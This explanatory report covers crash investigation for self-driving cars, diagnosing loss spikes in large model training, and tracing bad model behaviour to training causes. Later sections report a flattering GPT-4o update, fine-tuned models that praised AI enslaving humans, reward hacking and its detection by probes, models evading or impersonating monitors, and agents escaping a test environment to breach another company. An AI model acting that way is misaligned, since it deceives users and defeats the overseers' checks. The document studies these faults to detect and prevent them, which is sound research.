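A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. If one person died, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

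The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Less serious crashes happen more often, so researchers can learn about them sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analyzed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than expected from human drivers. Waymo's figures up to June 2025, covering 96 million miles, showed a 91% reduction.

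These are large reductions and good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate. However, Waymo's own staff made the comparison, and it depends on estimates of human crashes, which often go unreported. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because the average US rate implies only about one death in 96 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have a 35% chance of having no deaths over that distance.

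Software updates make the problem worse. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every two months, each version covers about 17 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths. Adding up the miles from all versions assumes that no update made the driving worse, but a regulator needs to know whether one did. The company can rerun old situations in a simulator, but the simulator, like Uber's 50,000 trips, may not include an unusual situation that the software handles badly.

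### What cars have to record

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on certain roads without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that logs when the system starts, stops, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The recorder must also identify the software version. These records help establish whether the driver or the software was in control, but if the software failed to brake, they wouldn't explain why.

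If a car has a crash recorder, US federal rules set the minimum data it must store, such as speed and braking in the 5 seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a rule extending this period to 20 seconds for later models. An order the agency first issued in 2021 has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. California law requires self-driving cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision.

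In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. It provides for inspectors who can demand information from companies and who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The UN and federal recording rules would have given investigators in Tempe little more than the Volvo's speed, its braking and who was in control. The investigators learned about the changing labels because Uber gave them its internal data. California's rule is more useful for an end-to-end model, because someone with the sensor data and the same version of the software can rerun the model. None of these rules requires a company to explain how a network chose a path.

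### Permitting cars and investigating crashes

In the University of York's guidance for safety-critical systems (*Interpretability requirements*), Rhys Ward distinguishes between projects that need to explain accidents afterwards and projects that can't allow any accidents. In the second kind, people need to be able to predict what the model will do. Developers therefore mostly need a global explanation of the model, while investigators need a local explanation of a single crash.

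If regulators had to wait for a global explanation of an end-to-end model, they would probably never permit one, and Waymo's injury figures suggest that this could lead to preventable crashes. People can trust a well-tested car without an explanation, as with the aircraft collision avoidance systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempted from needing one. The argument is weaker for a new car or a major software update, which doesn't yet have enough miles to justify that trust.

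Reviewers can fill part of this gap by reading the software, if it is readable. A reviewer who had read Uber's rule about discarding an object's history could have asked what would happen if the label kept changing, long before the cars had driven enough miles to reveal the problem. No current method lets a reviewer inspect an end-to-end model this way. A model's written reasons can suggest situations to test, but the evidence on Alpamayo is too mixed for a regulator to accept them as proof of how the car will behave. It would be safer to require tests on deliberately altered scenes, a gradual introduction on the road, and an independent braking system like the one Uber switched off.

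Crash investigators need some kind of explanation, because a record of 100 million safe miles doesn't explain why a car hit a particular person. But they don't necessarily have to interpret the network's internal activity. They can rerun the software on the recorded sensor data, changing one thing at a time, and see whether it still makes the same mistake. If the planned path changes when they erase the bicycle but leave the woman, they have learned something about the cause. They can do this only if the company has kept the data and the exact version of the software, and has to hand over both.

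## Failed training runs: finding why learning became unstable

When the training of a large model goes wrong, engineers can rerun part of it, as crash investigators rerun a car's software, but each rerun uses computers they need for the training itself. They want to learn the cause, and errors are costly because they may have to throw away work they have already paid for.

At each training step, a language model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the loss measures how badly it did. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch, so a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how much a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters, and a setting called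 the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments.

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a spike in the largest model from about 0.9 to about 18. For a moment, the model did worse than if it had guessed evenly among all 250,624 possible tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.4.

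Many spikes do little harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on a model of biological sequences and text, reports no meaningful difference on held-out data between checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike.

After a bad spike, engineers usually return to an earlier checkpoint and discard everything since. *K2-Horizon* reports 40 times when the largest model had to go back further than its latest checkpoint. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters in use, so those steps took more than twice as much compute as the larger BioMatrix model's entire run on 304 billion tokens. They were still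 less than 1% of the K2-Horizon run, but a run that never recovers wastes far more.

### The PaLM restarts

The loss spiked repeatedly while Google was training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes, while *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens. Google's engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped about 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike didn't come back.

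The spikes depended on both the skipped batches and the state the training had reached. The engineers later fed the same batches to the model from a different point in its training, and no spike occurred. If the data alone had caused the spikes, as a corrupted file might, they would have occurred there too.

The test doesn't identify what was wrong with that state. A checkpoint restores both the parameters and the optimizer's record of recent gradients, and either could have made the model vulnerable. Skipping hundreds of batches at once also leaves it unclear which of them mattered.

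Later evidence supports the view that the state matters. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) shows two runs that differ only in their random starting parameters but spike at different steps. In the K2-Horizon run, engineers resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. After a rollback to step 196,000, the model passed the same point without spiking, presumably on the same data. But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and engineers resumed more than forty times from one later checkpoint before a deeper rollback got the run past it. Rolling back avoided particular spikes but did not remove whatever made the model prone to them.

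Molybog and colleagues, who worked at Meta, blame the optimizer. Most large runs used Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter:

adjustment = learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

The division lets parameters with small gradients keep learning. But if the gradients suddenly grow, the average of their squares lags behind, and the adjustments can be too large until it catches up. *COPUS* attributes one kind of spike to this lag. Its runs tended to spike when engineers increased the batch size, because they raised the learning rate at the same time, while the average still reflected the old gradients.

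Molybog and colleagues claim more broadly that Adam can enter a state in which it makes large adjustments that are almost unrelated to the direction that would lower the loss. They saw prominent spikes in a model with 546 billion parameters, milder instability at 65 billion, and no similar instability at 30 or 7 billion. They acknowledge that confirming Adam is responsible would require training a similar model with a different optimizer.

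### Runaway attention scores

Engineers understand one fault in much more detail. Language models use attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Each part of the model that does this, called an attention head, computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another list called a key for each token it might attend to. It multiplies the query and key together to get a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

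weight of item *i* = e^(score *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all items

Suppose there are only two items. The table shows how their weights depend on the difference between their scores. The last column shows the rate at which a weight changes with that difference, which equals the product of the two weights.

| Difference in scores | Larger weight | Smaller weight | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
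| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The gradient is multiplied by this sensitivity before it reaches the queries and keys. At a difference of 50, the head puts all its weight on one item, and almost no gradient remains to correct it if that item is the wrong one.

Attention scores can grow quickly because they come from multiplying queries by keys, and both grow together. If every query and key becomes seven times as large, the scores become 49 times as large, so a difference of 1 between two scores becomes 49.

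Researchers had seen this fault in an image model with 22 billion parameters, which few people could afford to retrain just to study the fault. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced it in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. Their measurements suggest the scores grew because the queries and keys became larger, not because they became better aligned with each other.

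The remedy is to normalise the queries and keys, rescaling each one to a standard size before multiplying them. Others had already used it on the large image model. If each query and key contains 128 numbers, the score then can't exceed about 11, unless scale factors that the model learns raise it. With this change, Wortsman and colleagues could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate they tried. Without it, larger models failed at lower learning rates than smaller ones.

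The researchers also predicted that a bigger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, based on how the largest scores grew across smaller models. They then trained the bigger model at that rate, and it became unstable. The loss can't be used to predict instability this way while a model is still training well.

Molybog and colleagues caution that similar-looking failures in small and large models may have different causes. The same remedy worked at both sizes here, which makes a common cause more likely. But Wortsman and colleagues studied runs that slowly diverged, not sudden spikes, so their results don't show that runaway attention scores caused the spikes in PaLM.

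### The fix in full-size runs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a problem with growing attention scores while preparing to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters (unrelated to K2-Horizon). *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the largest scores soon exceeded 1,000 in a trial model with 53 billion parameters. The company was using Muon, a newer optimizer that improves a model more per token than Adam does but caused this problem more often. Replacing Adam therefore doesn't necessarily make training stable.

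Moonshot couldn't normalise the keys, because Kimi K2 stores them in a compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when in use. It invented a method called QK-Clip instead. After each step, the training program checks the largest score in every attention head. If the score is over 100, the program shrinks the parameters that produce that head's queries and keys:

new parameters = old parameters × √(100 ÷ largest score)

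For example, if a head's largest score is 400, the program halves both sets of parameters, which brings the score down to 100. Heads with lower scores stay as they are. Measuring the largest scores takes little compute because the software that computes attention already tracks them. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with QK-Clip, describes reducing these to one number per head with negligible extra work.

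Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest scores rose to the limit of 100 and stayed there at first, then fell to a stable range after about 30% of the run. Moonshot didn't train a second full-size model without clipping, so nobody knows how many spikes the method prevented. The largest K2-Horizon model had hundreds of spikes on a similar amount of text, but the two runs differ in too many ways to conclude that clipping was the reason.

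Marin, a project that develops language models in public, offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. During 2025, the training loss of its 32-billion-parameter model kept spiking. The engineers limited the size of the gradients and weight updates and skipped steps with unusual values, but nothing made much difference. They tolerated the spikes as long as the loss recovered, but after one spike it settled at a higher level than before, and they didn't know why. Skipping the step where that spike happened didn't help, and switching to the Muon optimizer only delayed the problem.

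The engineers finally added query and key normalisation in the middle of the run. The change disrupted the model at first, but the loss caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps. It ended up slightly better, and the spikes stopped. They had left normalisation out because trial models with 22 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly without it.

Marin's recovery suggests that attention was at fault, but the engineers restarted the learning rate from a low value at the same time, which could have helped. They chose the attention fix because it had worked for other teams.

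A score that keeps climbing is a better warning sign than a high score, which can also occur in a healthy model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that works normally. The scores came from heads that direct most of their attention to a fixed token, and the scores barely changed during further training. An engineer who saw only the number 4,800 might therefore try to fix a model that has no fault.

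### Causes that other training reports name

Some spikes do start with the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated for a whole sequence. The engineers also traced regular dips in the loss to their software, which had sorted the training texts so that copies of the same text were at the same position in each of 16 files. As a result, the model encountered familiar text 16 times per phase.

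*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the open OLMo 2 models, also finds long repeated sequences in many batches where spikes occurred. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one, or stop causing one after the engineers shuffled the data. Filtering out such text made spikes less frequent but didn't eliminate them. This fits the PaLM test, since repetitive text can set off a spike only when the model is in a vulnerable state.

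Other explanations are guesses. *BioMatrix* attributes its spikes to occasional batches with large gradients, which it calls likely because the data mix very different kinds of sequence, but it doesn't test this. *K2-Horizon* suggests that its spikes continued late into training because most of its runs held the learning rate at its peak. The smallest model, whose learning rate gradually fell, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% for the others. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that an earlier model from the same university, whose learning rate also fell, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40%. This is some evidence for the explanation, but the smallest model differs from the others in more than its learning rate.

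*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives a more thorough diagnosis of runs that look healthy for most of training and then get steadily worse without recovering. In these runs, the scores the model gives to each possible next token drift far from zero. In exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the model's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. But engineers usually train with numbers of limited precision to save time and memory. Near 1,000, a common 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 4, so it rounds scores of 1,000 and 1,001 to the same number, and probabilities that should be 0.73 and 0.27 both become 0.5.

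Chen and colleagues measured this rounding error by computing the scores at both low and high precision from the same internal activity. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lowering the precision of the model's final layer made the failure come sooner. When they computed that layer with 32-bit numbers, the scores still grew but the run stayed stable, so large scores did no visible damage without the low-precision rounding. Using a simpler optimizer for the final layer stopped the growth and also prevented the failures.

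In separate tests on brief spikes, they tried a remedy like PaLM's, skipping the batches that set off a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state, but this only postponed the next spike. All their models already normalised queries and keys, so that change to attention doesn't prevent every kind of instability. However, the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures.

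Nobody has settled what causes most spikes in the largest runs. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) blames the way Adam scales its adjustments. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several possibilities and calls the question open. One is that the learning rate becomes too high for the steepness of the loss. In the simplest case, a single parameter sits in a bowl-shaped valley, and each step changes its distance from the bottom as follows:

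new distance = old distance × (1 − learning rate × curvature)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step takes the parameter past the bottom but leaves it half as far away as before. With a curvature of 25, each step leaves it 1.5 times as far away, so the loss keeps rising. If the parameter then reaches a flatter region, training can settle again, which would look like a spike that recovers by itself. To help others study such spikes, LLM360, the open-model project behind K2-V2 and K2-Horizon, has published checkpoints from two major spikes in an earlier model and from the normal run over the same steps.

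### Measuring quantities and reading concepts

All the diagnoses so far relied on the data or on quantities such as attention scores, rounding error and the size of adjustments. Engineers know what these quantities mean because they designed the calculation. They didn't need to know what the model had learned, and none of the fixes used a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Measuring these quantities is a kind of looking inside the model, but it explains the learning process rather than what the model learned.

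Measuring attention scores is also more dependable than reading learned features, whose labels may be wrong. A score of 1,000 comes directly from the model's calculation, even if engineers disagree about whether it matters. They can test its importance by limiting the score, just as they would test a neuron's importance by switching it off.

Some quantities give earlier warning of a failure than others. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) presents ways to stabilise training based on the assumption that sudden growth in the gradient causes spikes. In the largest K2-Horizon model, however, a larger gradient made a spike more likely only within the next ten steps. The K2-Horizon team thinks this growth may simply be the start of the spike. An engineer who watched only the gradient would have little time to react, while the attention scores and rounding errors in the other studies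 grew well before the failure.

Some problems don't show up in the loss at all. Partway through a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on a mathematics test. The loss didn't spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The K2-Horizon report doesn't explain the drop.

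Reading learned concepts might help with problems of this kind. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers find out what a model has learned only afterwards. Goodfire wants to show them this during training. In its example, a model trains on basic mathematics written in the voice of a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient from this text into features, and found that the text would strengthen features for mathematics and pirate speech, along with less relevant ones such as sentences that begin with "So".

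This would probably add little for a loss spike, since engineers can read a batch to see whether it contains repetitive text. Features are also still forming early in training, and Goodfire acknowledges that their meanings can drift as a model learns, so a label from one checkpoint may be wrong at the next. Goodfire expects most of the near-term benefit to come after the main training, when developers are more likely to face a model that trained smoothly but picked up unwanted behaviour.

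## Failed training runs: tracing bad behaviour to its cause

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported no trouble with the training, such as a loss spike, but the model flattered users to an extreme degree. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it also urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions, and the problem became clear only when users complained.

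*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an OpenAI model update that was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression.

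OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, a user shows the model a bad business plan. The main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more common.

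OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, each of which looked beneficial, and thought that together they might have caused the problem. It didn't publish a rerun of the training without the thumbs-up reward, which would have tested the explanation.

A simple test for flattery would probably have stopped the GPT-4o release, and OpenAI said it would add one. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, argues that such tools might have let OpenAI trace its testers' unease to a specific change in the model, but nobody has shown that they would have worked on GPT-4o. Still, a company can write a test for flattery only once it suspects flattery, and the testers didn't yet suspect it.

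### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

Researchers have diagnosed another fault much more fully, partly because they caused it on purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions.

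Training on insecure code alone didn't make the model broadly harmful. In a comparison run, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write the same kind of flawed code without becoming harmful in other ways. The broader harm seemed to come from examples that implied a person willing to give insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

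In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into features. They gave the model the same questions before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

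A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so the team took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and strengthened or weakened them while the model ran. One affected harmful answers more than any other. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o, which had never been trained on the insecure code, give harmful answers. Weakening it made the fine-tuned model give fewer harmful answers.

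This suggests that the fine-tuning mostly taught GPT-4o to answer as a kind of character it had learned in earlier training. That would explain both of Betley and colleagues' results, since someone who secretly puts security flaws into other people's programs might well give malicious advice too, whereas someone helping with a security class would not.

The toxic persona explanation also fits how easily OpenAI repaired the model. Training it on 120 examples of secure code, 2% of the number that had caused the harmful behaviour, brought its rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Good examples on an unrelated subject also worked. But an engineer could have tried this repair without knowing about the feature, and its success is only indirect evidence for the explanation. The experiments that changed the feature directly are stronger evidence, though other features also had some effect, so the toxic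 persona is not the only cause.

The feature was more useful as a warning. OpenAI also fine-tuned models on mixtures of right and wrong answers, and the feature could be more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong. The behavioural test found no harmful answers until the share of wrong answers was several times higher.

Faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour. In one experiment, versions of a small language model were trained to bring up Italian food. Some learned this during their normal preference training, in which about 1.2% of the data showed the habit. Others learned it afterwards, from pairs of answers that differed only in whether they mentioned Italian food. The insecure-code model resembles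 the second kind, because all of its extra training taught the same behaviour. The GPT-4o update is closer to the first, because the data that made the model flatter people also taught it many other things.

### Checking the training data

OpenAI found the toxic persona feature after the damage was done. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to check data before training on it. The researchers choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt a model to answer the same questions once with the trait and once without it. They average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract:

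persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers can then measure how far a model's activity lies along this direction. When they fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the distance a model's activity moved along the direction correlated closely with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards (between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

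The researchers judge a training example in advance by comparing its answer with the one the model would give before training. Suppose the example's answer scores 3 on the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer scores 1. Training on the example will tend to make the model more flattering, because its answers have to shift towards the one in the data. If the model's own answer also scored 3, perhaps because the user had asked for a compliment, the example would change little.

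This method picked out examples from a large collection of real conversations, and training a model on them did increase the trait. Another language model used to judge the text hadn't flagged some of these examples as suspicious. Romantic role-play, for instance, scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for making things up. The method's main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first, so a developer who had never thought about flattery wouldn't have built a vector for it.

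A developer can instead start from a bad answer and search the training data for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) matches the words of a model's response against everything the model trained on, which for the largest open OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It highlights the passages that appear in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If a model repeats a false claim word for word, this may reveal the source. But a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer, and the search can miss documents that did. For example, the harmful advice from the insecure-code model would share hardly any words with the programs that led to it.

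Goodfire has traced a change in the behaviour of Olmo 3, a model made by the non-profit institute Ai2, to training examples that don't contain the model's answer. Ai2 described the work in September 2026. Olmo 3 had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. This made it more capable, but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then changed the training and measured whether the model became safer without losing its gains in capability.

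Anyone who read one of these pairs could see the problem, but the data set contained hundreds of thousands of them. Goodfire also predicted which behaviours the pairs would strengthen before running the full training, without first listing behaviours to look for. It predicted, for example, that Olmo would become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but no one would have written a test for it. The same method might reveal a more serious change that developers haven't imagined, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

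Ai2 made these experiments possible by publishing its training data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Outsiders don't have these for most commercial models and may have only the finished model to work from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for that situation. One language model turns another model's internal activity into a written description, and a third tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the first and third models for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

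In a test, AI agents with this tool were better than agents using other methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The tool's training doesn't require its descriptions to be faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means. The tool can help identify what is wrong with a model, but an investigator still needs the training data to say which examples caused the problem.

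### Transcripts, searches and retraining

Before turning to interpretability, engineers should usually try easier ways to find a cause, such as reading what the model wrote. In OpenAI's study of personas, some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers through reinforcement learning wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona" in their stated reasoning. A person reading those transcripts could have formed much the same hypothesis as the team with the sparse autoencoder. But a model's stated reasoning can leave out what affected its answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed, and the original insecure-code model wrote no reasoning.

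OpenAI now combines both kinds of evidence, Business Today reports. Probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can go through the full transcript. OpenAI tested the system on the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, it took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training. Business Today doesn't say whether the probes caught anything that the models reading the transcripts would have missed, so these results support close monitoring in general but don't show that examining internal activity helped.

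Searching the training data works well when engineers know what to search for. Once Ai2 knew that Olmo had become too willing to help with harmful requests, it could have asked a language model to find every pair in which the preferred answer helped with such a request. But a search for insecure code would have flagged both of Betley and colleagues' data sets, though only one made the model broadly harmful, so engineers would have found the right examples without learning what was wrong with them.

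The most direct test of a suspect batch of data is to retrain the model without it. If the bad behaviour disappears, the batch was at least part of the cause, whatever an analysis of the model's features suggested. When there are many suspect batches, engineers can remove half of them, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. If one of 64 batches is at fault, this takes six retraining runs. That is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but much less so for a long one on a large model.

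Halving also fails if two batches are each enough to cause the fault, because whichever half is removed, the other may still contain one of them. And if the cause is a combination of changes, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o, removing any one of them may fix the model, so each can look like the sole cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal method for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. A company could in principle use it to work out how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward.

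Interpretability can save time and money by narrowing down which data sets might have caused the bad behaviour. Suppose there are 20 possible data sets and each retraining run costs $50,000. Testing them one at a time would cost up to $1 million. If an analysis of the model's features correctly narrows the cause to three data sets, the cost falls to at most $150,000. If the analysis is wrong, the company pays for three runs without finding the cause and then has to test the other 17 data sets. The saving depends on how often such analyses are right, which is as unclear here as it is in biology.

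### Rewarding a model for how it reached an answer

Developers try to learn the cause of a fault so that they can fix the model. Goodfire has proposed using a model's internal signals to prevent faults during training. The fault it has studied most is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it while the model is running.

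In November 2026 Goodfire added such a probe to the reward. Booth describes the main experiment in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a report for TIME. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary rewards for correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time, but they almost never opened it when a probe for reward hacking lowered their reward.

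Goodfire then gave both models chess problems, again with an answer sheet. The model trained with ordinary rewards looked at the sheet 99% of the time, while the model penalised using the probe on the mathematics puzzles looked less than 1% of the time. The effect of the penalty carried over to a new task, which is more useful than a model learning to avoid one particular file.

A program that recorded which files the models opened could have penalised this cheating without a probe. Such a record also lets the researchers count the cheating independently, so they know that the models stopped opening the file and didn't just change the activity that the probe measures. To show that the probe is better, they would need to compare a penalty based on it with one based on the record and see which penalty's effect carries over to chess. Probes would matter more for faults that leave no such record.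 In another test, Goodfire penalised answers influenced by a model's internal concept of sycophancy, and the model became less sycophantic.

Goodfire also used the method to discourage image models from relying on misleading cues in medical pictures. When developers know about a cue, such as the left-right marker on an X-ray, it is simpler to cover it in the training images. An internal signal might help when the cue overlaps with the disease, as the colour of the light does in a photograph of a mole. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, hopes developers can use the same approach to make a model ignore an applicant's gender when it screens CVs.

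All these tests used models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read, but Goodfire hasn't yet shown this with its method. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who studies the interpretability of language models, told TIME that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use depends partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns.

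### Hiding the signal and keeping the fault

Many researchers have avoided training on internal signals because a model can satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour. With a probe in the reward, training favours whatever scores highest on

reward = task score − penalty weight × probe reading

Suppose a model solves 60% of puzzles honestly, for an average reward of 0.6. Cheating always gives the right answer, for a reward of 1, but the probe's score is 0.9. With a penalty weight of 1, the reward for cheating falls to 0.1, and training moves the model towards honest work. But there may be another way to cheat, using internal activity for which the probe's score is only 0.1, leaving a reward of 0.9. If the model uses this second method even occasionally during training, the reward will make it more common than honest work.

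The company would then be worse off than if it had never used the probe in training, because the model would still cheat and the probe would no longer detect it. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, since training strengthens whatever scores well, just as it strengthened flattery in GPT-4o.

Monitors that read text can also work at the start of training and fail later. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for a language model to detect, and others that fooled the judging model by impersonating it.

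Fel told TIME that a pattern that changes isn't necessarily lost. In Goodfire's experiments, recalibrating the probe could recover the signal, and more elaborate statistical methods could find combinations of signals that a simple probe missed. This helps only if someone notices that the probe needs recalibrating, which requires other evidence of the fault. A sensible precaution would be to keep a second set of tests that are never used in the reward, including some that measure behaviour directly. If the probe's readings fall but the model still cheats on those tests, training has hidden the signal.

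Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to penalising detected cheating. When a monitor catches the model cheating, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters. Removing those parameters after training largely removes the tendency to cheat. In their experiments, this also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

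Anthropic's work on persona vectors includes a similar idea. The researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then left it out when they used the model. Because the vector already supplied the trait, there was less pressure on the model to learn it from the data. Neither method rewards the model for hiding the fault from a detector, but both require someone to identify the fault first, at least roughly.

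### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, to examine its models and safeguards from within (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and use its software to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve the models' alignment. This could be the method's first published trial on unreleased models of the largest size.

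Goodfire's findings under the agreement are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This arrangement differs from an ordinary audit. It is reasonable for debugging, since those researchers are the people who can change the training, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know whether the models are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

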